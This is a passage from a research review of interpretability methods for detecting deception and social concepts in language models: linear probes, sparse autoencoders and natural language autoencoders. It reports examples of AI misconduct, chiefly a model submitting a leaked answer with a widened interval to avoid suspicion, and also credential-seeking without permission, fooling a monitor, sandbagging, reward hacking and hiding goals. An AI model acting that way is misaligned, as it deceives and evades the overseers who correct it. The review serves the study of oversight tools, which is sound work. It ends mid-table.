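In the other, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and accidentally returned the answer. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the leaked figure but widened its confidence interval so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

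This transcript is a good example of misleading someone without getting the main fact wrong, because the submitted figure was correct but the model gave a false impression of where it came from. However, the model also reasoned out loud about how the interval would look, so the features may have been responding to that reasoning rather than to an unstated plan. It is also only one transcript, and the researchers chose it because it was alarming.

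Steering results give auditors reason to be cautious about suppressing such features. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made this less likely because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also made it less likely, because the model stopped considering that approach and used ordinary means instead. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and its wrongness. A deception feature could therefore help stop a model from deceiving people.

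### Probes trained on instructed lies

The usual starting point for deception probes is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Their method uses a list of factual statements and system prompts that tell a model either to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the last five words of each statement and trained a linear probe on the activations at the five tokens before the cut. To score a new response, they average the probe's scores over the response's tokens.

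A monitor needs a cut-off score as well as a ranking of responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by repeating an error in the released code, which chose the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score for each response. Correcting the error lowered the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

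Cooney and colleagues also tested the probe on a wider range of prompted lies, based on trivia questions that the model could answer correctly when asked neutrally. On the two Qwen models they examined most closely, its median AUROC was 0.91, but this fell to 0.75 on versions of the models trained to hide something. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe could still rank some of the trained lies above honest answers, but with the cut-off chosen on ordinary text it did little better than guessing.

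Across 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tested, including two activation probes, were better at catching lies told on instruction in more capable models. The correlations between detector performance and general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Extrapolating this result to lies that a model tells for its own reasons would be risky, because the probes performed much worse on lies that models were trained to tell.

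Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why probes transfer badly. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Two come from a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot that can trade on inside information and then has to answer questions about it. The third is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

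| Test set | Probe trained on role-play | Probe using directions chosen by a language model | Probe using the best few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the insider trade | 0.874 | Little room to improve | Little room to improve |
| Reporting the insider trade | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit. Yoo and Skapars split the role-playing activations into 100 principal components and used labelled examples from the test domain to choose the 8 to 15 that transferred best. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data, so a useful direction was available there. The ordinary probe missed it because it relied on features peculiar to role-play. For the middle column, a language model read the examples that activated each component most and least, and judged whether the contrast would carry over to other situations.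 This method used no test data and recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen components while the model was running, so we don't know whether the model uses them.

*Rift* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a more general concept. It reports that a probe built on Qwen also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Activations from different models have different sizes, so the method describes each one by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared reference inputs. The probe also worked when the training and test lies came from different kinds of prompt, and the signal was much the same across languages, so one prompt's wording is unlikely to explain the results. But the lies came from templates, so the common factor could be that the instructions call for a false answer. This is useful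 to detect, but it is different from wanting someone to believe the answer.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested the opposite idea, that different kinds of deception need different probes. The researchers trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception in Gemma 2 9B. For 8 of the types, the matching probe was among the three best at detecting that type. Random ranking would produce this for about three types, so there is some specialisation. But many probes did well on types such as hoaxes and forgery, which suggests a shared signal. The paper interprets this signal as deceptive intent, but leaves open how to separate it from the signals specific to each type.

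### Lies of different types

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on more varied lies, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Existing detectors often did little better than guessing on it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four of its datasets to test whether detection depends on the type of lie, the layer or the kind of activation. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, reading layers 20% and 66% of the way through the network. For the last column, the researchers asked the model whether its response was deceptive, filled in "No" as its reply, then trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half.

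| The lie | Layer at 20% | Layer at 66% | Trained on the same set, layer at 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about the model itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| A denial that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| A wrong multiple-choice answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A denial that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

Neither depth was better overall. The AUROC of 0.14 in the last row means that the probe usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that "I don't know how to do that" resembles the polite refusals of an honest assistant, while the honest answer contains alarming material. Either way, a low score on this kind of lie would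 wrongly reassure an auditor.

The near-perfect scores in the last column show that the activations separate the two groups within each dataset. As with BigToM, the separation could come from a cue specific to the dataset.

Moustafa and colleagues also varied the lies used for training, adding 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. At the deeper layer, fabrications helped most in catching the model's false claims about itself, and omissions helped most with both kinds of lie about hazardous topics. Training without the extra examples worked best for the gender secret. A mixture of all three types was never best. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, so the exact ordering may not be reliable.

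In Gemma-2-27B, the linear probe averaged 0.50 across the four datasets on ordinary, dense activations and 0.48 on sparse autoencoder features. Both scores are equivalent to guessing, so they can't show which representation is better. Probes trained on the test sets give a fairer comparison, and they averaged 0.77 on both. Sparse features seem to preserve the information that separates the groups without making it easier to find.

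### Lies that a transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, distinguish contextual falsehoods from introspective ones. A model tells a contextual falsehood if, for example, it reads that a file is empty and then tells the user the file is full, which anyone with the transcript can spot. An introspective falsehood, such as falsely denying a hidden goal, can't be detected this way. The researchers trained probes almost entirely on contextual falsehoods and tested whether these probes could detect introspective ones.

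The training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many consist of an existing conversation followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply. The original answer and the reply can each be true or false. An honest confession can therefore follow a lie, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting a lie earlier in the conversation. The probes range from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers.

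The clearest test used two models, each trained to pursue a different hidden goal. Both denied having one of these goals, so only one of them was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the transformer probe distinguished the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used models developed in China, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Every type of probe they used reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest.

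These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but a simple baseline did about as well on the hidden goals. The baseline is to ask the model whether it responded truthfully and compare the scores it gives to the two possible replies. Across eight models with hidden goals, the baseline's median AUROC was 0.913 and the transformer probe's was 0.908. The information was already in the model's output scores, so a probe wasn't needed to find it. A probe might still be harder for a model to fool, but this experiment did not test that.

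Hollinsworth and colleagues say they look for statements the model takes to be false, and do not try to detect intent or misleading truths. Their follow-up questions get around part of this limitation. The reply "all the tests pass" is true after the model has deleted the failing test, but if the researcher asks "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fills in the answer "No", the transcript now contains a falsehood. They used this question to look for hidden side tasks in 14 simulated work scenarios. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the model's actions as text. The wording of the question made little difference in large models but changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest. The method also works better when the researcher knows roughly what to ask about.

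### The objection to lie detectors

All of these probes need labelled examples of lies, and a false sentence is a lie only if the model takes it to be false when producing it. Levinstein and Herrmann raised problems of this kind in *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) credit their earlier discussion and set out the difficulties in detail in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

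Prompts can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make the model admit otherwise. They argue that the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Researchers who had confirmed in a separate conversation that the model knew it was Gemini would have labelled the same sentence a lie.

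Role-play raises a similar problem. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. A novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader, so a probe trained on such examples may learn to detect fiction rather than deception.

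Intent is even harder to label because it depends on why the model said something. Smith and colleagues compare three cases. A stick insect deceives birds through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door to be let out to play because it has learned that this works, without considering what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. To tell the dog's behaviour from the poker player's, a researcher has to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned a habit.

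The same ambiguity affects trained models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe some applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor, but it may simply have learned to use harsher wording without planning to hide anything.

A model may give a deliberately false answer without meaning to deceive. In an early version of one of the Liars' Bench datasets, the user says that a correct answer will help them build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Automatic labelling would count the wrong letter as deception, even though the model had told the user what it was doing.

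Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and work out what it believes from what it does. They are uncertain about both in a language model. A model that only writes text also takes no separate actions that researchers could compare with its words. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools and change files may be easier to study for this reason.

One workaround is to use the model's written reasoning as the label. If the model writes "I will tell the user the file is missing so that they stop looking", the intent is hard to dispute. But every positive example then contains a statement of intent, so a probe may learn to recognise such statements and fail on a model that does not write out its plans. Cooney and colleagues describe the general problem as circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie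 detection. The lies used for testing must therefore be detectable in at least one setting, which may not be true of the most worrying lies.

This objection matters more to an auditor who wants to certify what a model believes than to one looking for reasons to investigate. A signal that doesn't distinguish between lying, role-play and guilt can still help an auditor find a transcript worth reading, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, but it can't support a statement such as "this model has no intention of misleading us".

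### Making someone believe something false

None of the studies covered here has separated the concept of causing a false belief in someone from the concept of saying something false, though some come close. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on omissions, which can mislead without a false statement, but tested them on wrong answers and false denials. Lim and colleagues studied withheld information, but the user in their prompts was not led to believe anything false. The features that were active when Claude Mythos Preview widened its confidence interval may relate to a false impression, but that case had no matched control.

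The experiment would not be hard to design, because a listener's belief and a statement's truth can vary independently. Suppose Anna left the office at ten and her manager asks about her morning.

| | The manager ends up believing that Anna stayed | The manager does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anna says something false | "I was here all morning", to a manager who trusts her | "I was here all morning", to a manager who watched her leave |
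| Anna says something true | "I was at my desk at nine", to a manager who trusts her | "I was at my desk at nine", to a manager who watched her leave |

A probe for false statements should separate the rows, and a probe for induced false belief should separate the columns. Most deception datasets in effect contain only the first and last cells, and training on those alone would leave the two concepts indistinguishable. The examples would also need to vary how the manager learns the truth, as with the altered BigToM stories.

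Another control would replace the manager with a machine, as Zaitchik replaced the mistaken person with a photograph. Anna could hold a warm cup against a thermostat so it registers the wrong temperature and turns the heating off. A probe for induced false belief should respond to the manager version but not the thermostat version.

This design avoids much of the labelling problem, because the researcher writes the story and so decides what Anna and her manager believe. It would show whether a network recognises the act of misleading someone, not whether the network intends to mislead anyone. A direction that passed both controls could then be tested on the model's own replies to users. If the direction became active when the model made a true but misleading statement, the auditor would have a specific reason to intervene on it and see whether the reply changed.

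## Searching for social concepts nobody thought to test for

A probe can find only what its labels describe. An auditor who tests a science-only model for belief, desire and deception would not learn whether it represents embarrassment or flattery unless someone thought to test for those too. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so the auditor can look through its features for anything to do with people.

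### More concepts than numbers

Each activation in a language model contains only a few thousand numbers, but the model needs to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

A toy network with two numbers in its activations can store three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). A linear probe can read each concept by using its direction as the weights. If only the second concept is present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.6, 0.8) and the three readings are −0.6, 1 and −0.28. Setting negative readings to zero gives the correct answer of 0, 1 and 0. If the second and third concepts are both present, the activation is (−1.2, 0) and each of them reads 0.72 instead of 1, because their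 directions interfere.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many numbers an activation needs to store m concepts when at most k of them are present at once. If a linear probe must be able to read every concept, the count grows roughly as k² log m, so the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the size of the activation. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(m/k) numbers are enough. A network could therefore store concepts that no linear probe reads accurately. Adding a bias and a cut-off to the probe, as a sparse autoencoder does, hardly changes the result.

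### From an activation to a labelled feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train on activations from a frozen model. Templeton and colleagues used this version:

f_i = max(0, e_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The encoder computes each feature's activity f_i by multiplying the activation x by the feature's weights e_i, adding a bias b_i and replacing negative results with zero. The decoder approximates x by adding up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by f_i, plus a fixed vector c. The loss is the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i very long.

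Suppose an autoencoder trained on the toy network has recovered the network's three directions, with both biases at zero and λ at 0.2. For the activation (−1, 1.75), the encoder's sums are −1, 2 and −0.8, so only the second feature is active, with a value of 2. The decoder rebuilds the activation as 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.0625 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, for a loss of 0.4625. The autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly by setting the second feature to 2.1875 and the first to 0.3125, but the penalty would then be 0.5, which is more than the total loss with one feature. Training therefore favors using one active feature, even with a small error.

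At this point the feature is only a number and a direction. To label it, a researcher looks at which texts activate it:

| Text | Activation of the second feature |
|---|---|
| Priya drove to the old office, unaware that the firm had moved | 2.0 |
| Tom thanked the wrong twin | 1.8 |
| The satnav still shows the bridge, which closed last year | 1.7 |
| Priya drove to the new office | 0 |
| The bridge closed last year | 0 |

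A reader who saw only the first two lines would label the feature "a person is mistaken". The third line suggests "wrong or out-of-date information", which is much less worrying to find in a science-only model. Real dictionaries are too large to label by hand, so researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. To test the label, they can have a language model use it to mark new texts, then check how well the marks match the feature's activations.

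Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. There is no single right size. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Larger dictionaries also had features for concepts that smaller ones lacked, including a group for earthquakes.

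"Scaling Monosemanticity" used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the labels of a few features matched the texts that activated them. The match was very good for strong activations and worse for weak ones. Measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present was harder, because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. Without that measurement, an auditor who finds a "mistaken person" feature inactive can't be sure that the concept is absent.

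### Searching for people in the dictionary

The obvious way to search is to look through the labels for words such as "belief", "jealous" or "trust". Templeton and colleagues relied more on prompts. They wrote a set of prompts about a concept, kept the features that were active on all of them, and removed those also active on a contrasting set.

They also ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's answer, which gave different results from ranking by activation strength. In one example, John asks to be left alone and the model has to complete a sentence about how he feels. The two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for people wanting time to themselves and one for sadness. By activation strength, the second-ranked feature was for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", and the third was for the word "alone". In another example, the model had to name the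 capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect on the answer, and the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by activation. An auditor who reads only the most active features on a story could easily miss the model's inference about a character.

Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, and removed features that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included one for people who insincerely say they are fine, one for ghosts and souls, and one for employees doing their job in a service role. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train probes for these. Templeton and colleagues warn that such features don't imply that the model has feelings, since it may use features for emotions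 while explaining that it has none.

### What a dictionary leaves out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs that they could find. To check each borough, they gave the model its name, generated labels for the five most active features on the last token, and had a person judge whether any label specifically identified the borough.

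They then tried to predict which concepts get a feature, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). The main factor was how often the concept's name occurred in text like the dictionary's training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

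| Features in the dictionary | Share that are dead | Live features | Frequency giving an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | About 1 million | Slightly below once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | Slightly below once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | About 12 million | Slightly below once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, finding a dedicated feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live features. A feature for something that occurs once in 20 million tokens would probably meet the definition of a dead feature, so auditors who discard dead features may miss the rare concepts they are looking for.

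This is a serious problem for a dictionary trained on chemistry text, because a feature reduces the loss only when its concept occurs. Suppose a feature for one kind of reaction would be active once in 10,000 tokens and reduce the squared error by 0.01 each time, while a feature for somebody being mistaken would be active once in 50 million tokens and reduce it by 0.5. Averaged over all tokens, the reaction feature would reduce the error a hundred times as much. Training would split reactions into finer and finer types long before it produced a feature for mistaken people, even if the network represented them clearly. The information can still be present without a dedicated feature, because several features together can specify a concept. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City.

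The auditor could avoid some of this by training the dictionary on different text. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude's training data or the dictionary's determined the frequency threshold, because the two were very similar. If the dictionary's data determined it, an auditor could run the science-only model on stories about people and train the dictionary on those activations, so that social scenes would be common in its data. As with probes, the auditor would need an untrained copy of the network as a baseline.

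Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case where the choice of text mattered. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. A dictionary trained on generic text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a dictionary trained on the documents describing those errors and failed with one that wasn't. Auditors may therefore need the text that taught a model a hidden concept before a dictionary can reveal that concept to them.

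Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can have different features, because an autoencoder's training problem, unlike logistic regression's, is not convex and the result can depend on the random starting weights. A concept might get a feature in one run and none in the next, so an auditor should train several dictionaries before concluding much from a missing feature. The auditor would also need dictionaries for more than one layer. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model did.

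### False discoveries and wrong labels

The opposite risk is false positives. If an auditor tests whether each of 32,768 features is more active on stories about people, and the test wrongly passes 5% of irrelevant features, chance alone could produce up to about 1,600 apparent discoveries.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical remedy called knockoffs to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each feature, the method creates a random decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with the labels. A logistic regression then uses the features and decoys together, and each feature's score is

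W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its decoy|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are flukes. To keep false discoveries to about 10%, the method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

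Of the 512 features tested, 129 scored above the threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 scored −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. When two features carry the same information, the regression may give most of the weight to one of them, and a feature that is irrelevant to film reviews may detect something else. The guarantee is also approximate, because the decoys are generated as if activations followed a bell curve, while a sparse feature is usually zero. The main drawback for an auditor is that Enkhbayar tested only the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, which probably excluded rarely evoked social concepts.

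Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature in the language model Gemma-2-9B that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because the feature wasn't active on the French phrase. Its label was accurate for English, but an auditor would have been wrong to treat the feature as the model's general concept of a living room.

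### Is a dictionary better than a probe?

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether features help with a practical task by comparing them with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a tweet is happy. To build each feature-based probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two answers.

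For each question, they chose the best method on validation data, as a researcher would have to in practice, and then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this first with only ordinary methods, then with feature-based probes added. In the second round, they chose a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 questions, but the average AUROC fell slightly. Adding these probes also didn't help when examples were few, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. When the test texts differed in style or language from the training texts, feature-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

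They also show that a weak comparison can easily make the method look better than it is. A feature-based probe that used every token of the text beat an ordinary probe that used only the last token in 19.6% of cases, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but argue that the tests put autoencoders to the wrong use. In each of the 113 questions the researcher already knows the concept, and an autoencoder's reconstruction can't contain more information about it than the original activation. They think autoencoders are most useful for listing concepts that nobody had specified. As an example, they describe research that used autoencoders to find features of news headlines that predict how many people click. This produced better hypotheses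 than other methods, including asking a language model directly.

The experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues partly support this reply. One of their features seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, but it repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, a punctuation feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues rightly point out that an ordinary probe also led to both discoveries once they examined which texts it marked, but in both cases they had first noticed the problem through a feature.

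Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do little damage when researchers use them for discovery. If a feature suggests that headlines about protest get more clicks, researchers can label the headlines themselves and check. For an auditor, this argument covers only false alarms. If a dictionary suggests that a science-only model represents flattery, the auditor can write matched examples and train a probe. But if the dictionary has no feature for flattery, nothing prompts the auditor to check for it. Dictionaries are therefore useful for finding more concepts to test, but they are poor evidence that the list is complete.

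### Describing activations in English

In May 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features after training, whereas a natural language autoencoder uses the description as its code.

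The method uses two modified copies of the model it studies.

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it. The researchers put an activation into the gap, in place of a word's vector, and the verbaliser writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor contains only the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and converts its own activation at the final token into a guess at the original.

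Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the guess. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increases as the distance shrinks. This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on Claude's summaries of ordinary text, then add a penalty during the main training stage. They measure the reconstructions with the same R² score that Gurnee and Tegmark used for years of death. The score is 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an outside replication on Qwen that reached 0.7.

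Unprompted descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. In one conversation this began before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A probe for users' native languages would also have revealed the model's assumption about the user, but nobody had a reason to build one.

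Editing these descriptions can also change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from the instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random vector did. This suggests that the description captured something the model was using, although the researchers note that the behaviour depends heavily on small details of the prompt.

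Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the method on the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 by asking an AI auditor to find the hidden motivation behind the model's habits. Without access to the training data that had created the motivation, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

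That is an improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the model's creators had deliberately planted something for it to find. The result also depended on the layer, as a verbaliser trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the motivation behind them. Describing every token also becomes too expensive to be practical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens.

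### When the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often contain false claims. The verbaliser sometimes quotes sentences that are not in the text, and for a passage about Korean historical records it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to check individual claims. These tests all concern claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes cannot be checked in a similar way, because nobody knows the right answer.

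A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an experiment by Chalnev on a similar system. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. A fingerprint similarly identifies a person without describing them. The paper also reports that the publicly released natural language autoencoders mostly summarise their input.

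The two copies could develop a private code, in which false wording carries information that the reconstructor has learned to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude, since paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) consistently found such codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. The Claude results are more relevant to real models, but the artificial setting shows that the training objective does not prevent a code.

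For a science-only model, the biggest difficulty is where the verbaliser gets its knowledge of people. If it starts as a copy of a model that knows nothing about them, it has to learn about their feelings and mistakes from the summaries, which describe ordinary text. It might then describe a mistaken person when the activation contains only an out-of-date fact. An auditor could test this by changing "a person is mistaken" to "a thermostat is wrong" in the description and comparing the two reconstructions. If the second were just as close to the original activation, the mention of a person would be very weak evidence that the activation represents one.

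### Comparing two models

An auditor could also compare two models instead of searching one model for everything it represents. Peng and colleagues describe two studies that run sparse autoencoders on text written by different models and keep the features that distinguish one model from the other. One study found that OLMo2-13B was better than the smaller OLMo2-7B at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference that people probably wouldn't have thought to test for in advance.

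The comparison can also use activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, subtracted the original models' activations from theirs, and gave the differences to a verbaliser. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. The method was worse than the best existing ones at detecting models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, but it beat a baseline without access to the models' internals.

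Secret words help test a common objection to all such methods, that the verbaliser may simply be reconstructing the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same kind of model and gives the same user message to every model built from a given base, so the verbaliser can't infer from the message which word a particular model is hiding.

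Subtraction works only between models whose activations have the same layout, such as a model and a lightly retrained copy of it. A science-only model trained from scratch would have a different layout from an ordinary model, so subtracting their activations would give a meaningless result. If the developers had instead made the science-only model by removing knowledge of people from an ordinary model, the auditor could subtract their activations and read a description of what had changed. But any knowledge of people that survived the removal would be in both models, so the subtraction would cancel it out.

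## How a probe misses knowledge that is present

A probe can miss a concept even after a researcher has named it, written matched examples and trained the probe to find it. A sparse autoencoder can also miss a concept, because its dictionary has no entry for it.

One accurate probe is enough to show that a concept is decodable, once the researcher has ruled out word cues, but an inaccurate probe shows only that one classifier could not predict the concept from the activations it was given on the inputs tested. To prove that the concept isn't decodable, every possible probe would have to fail, and nobody can try them all. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore advise against concluding from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property.

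Failed probes still provide some evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong evidence that the concept is absent, though later work could overturn that conclusion. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) suggests that when the question is whether a network needs a property for its task, a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because networks encode many properties they never use. Both arguments depend on the attempts being varied enough to find the concept if it was there.

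### The Othello network

The best-known failure involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. The trained model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

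Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

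| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
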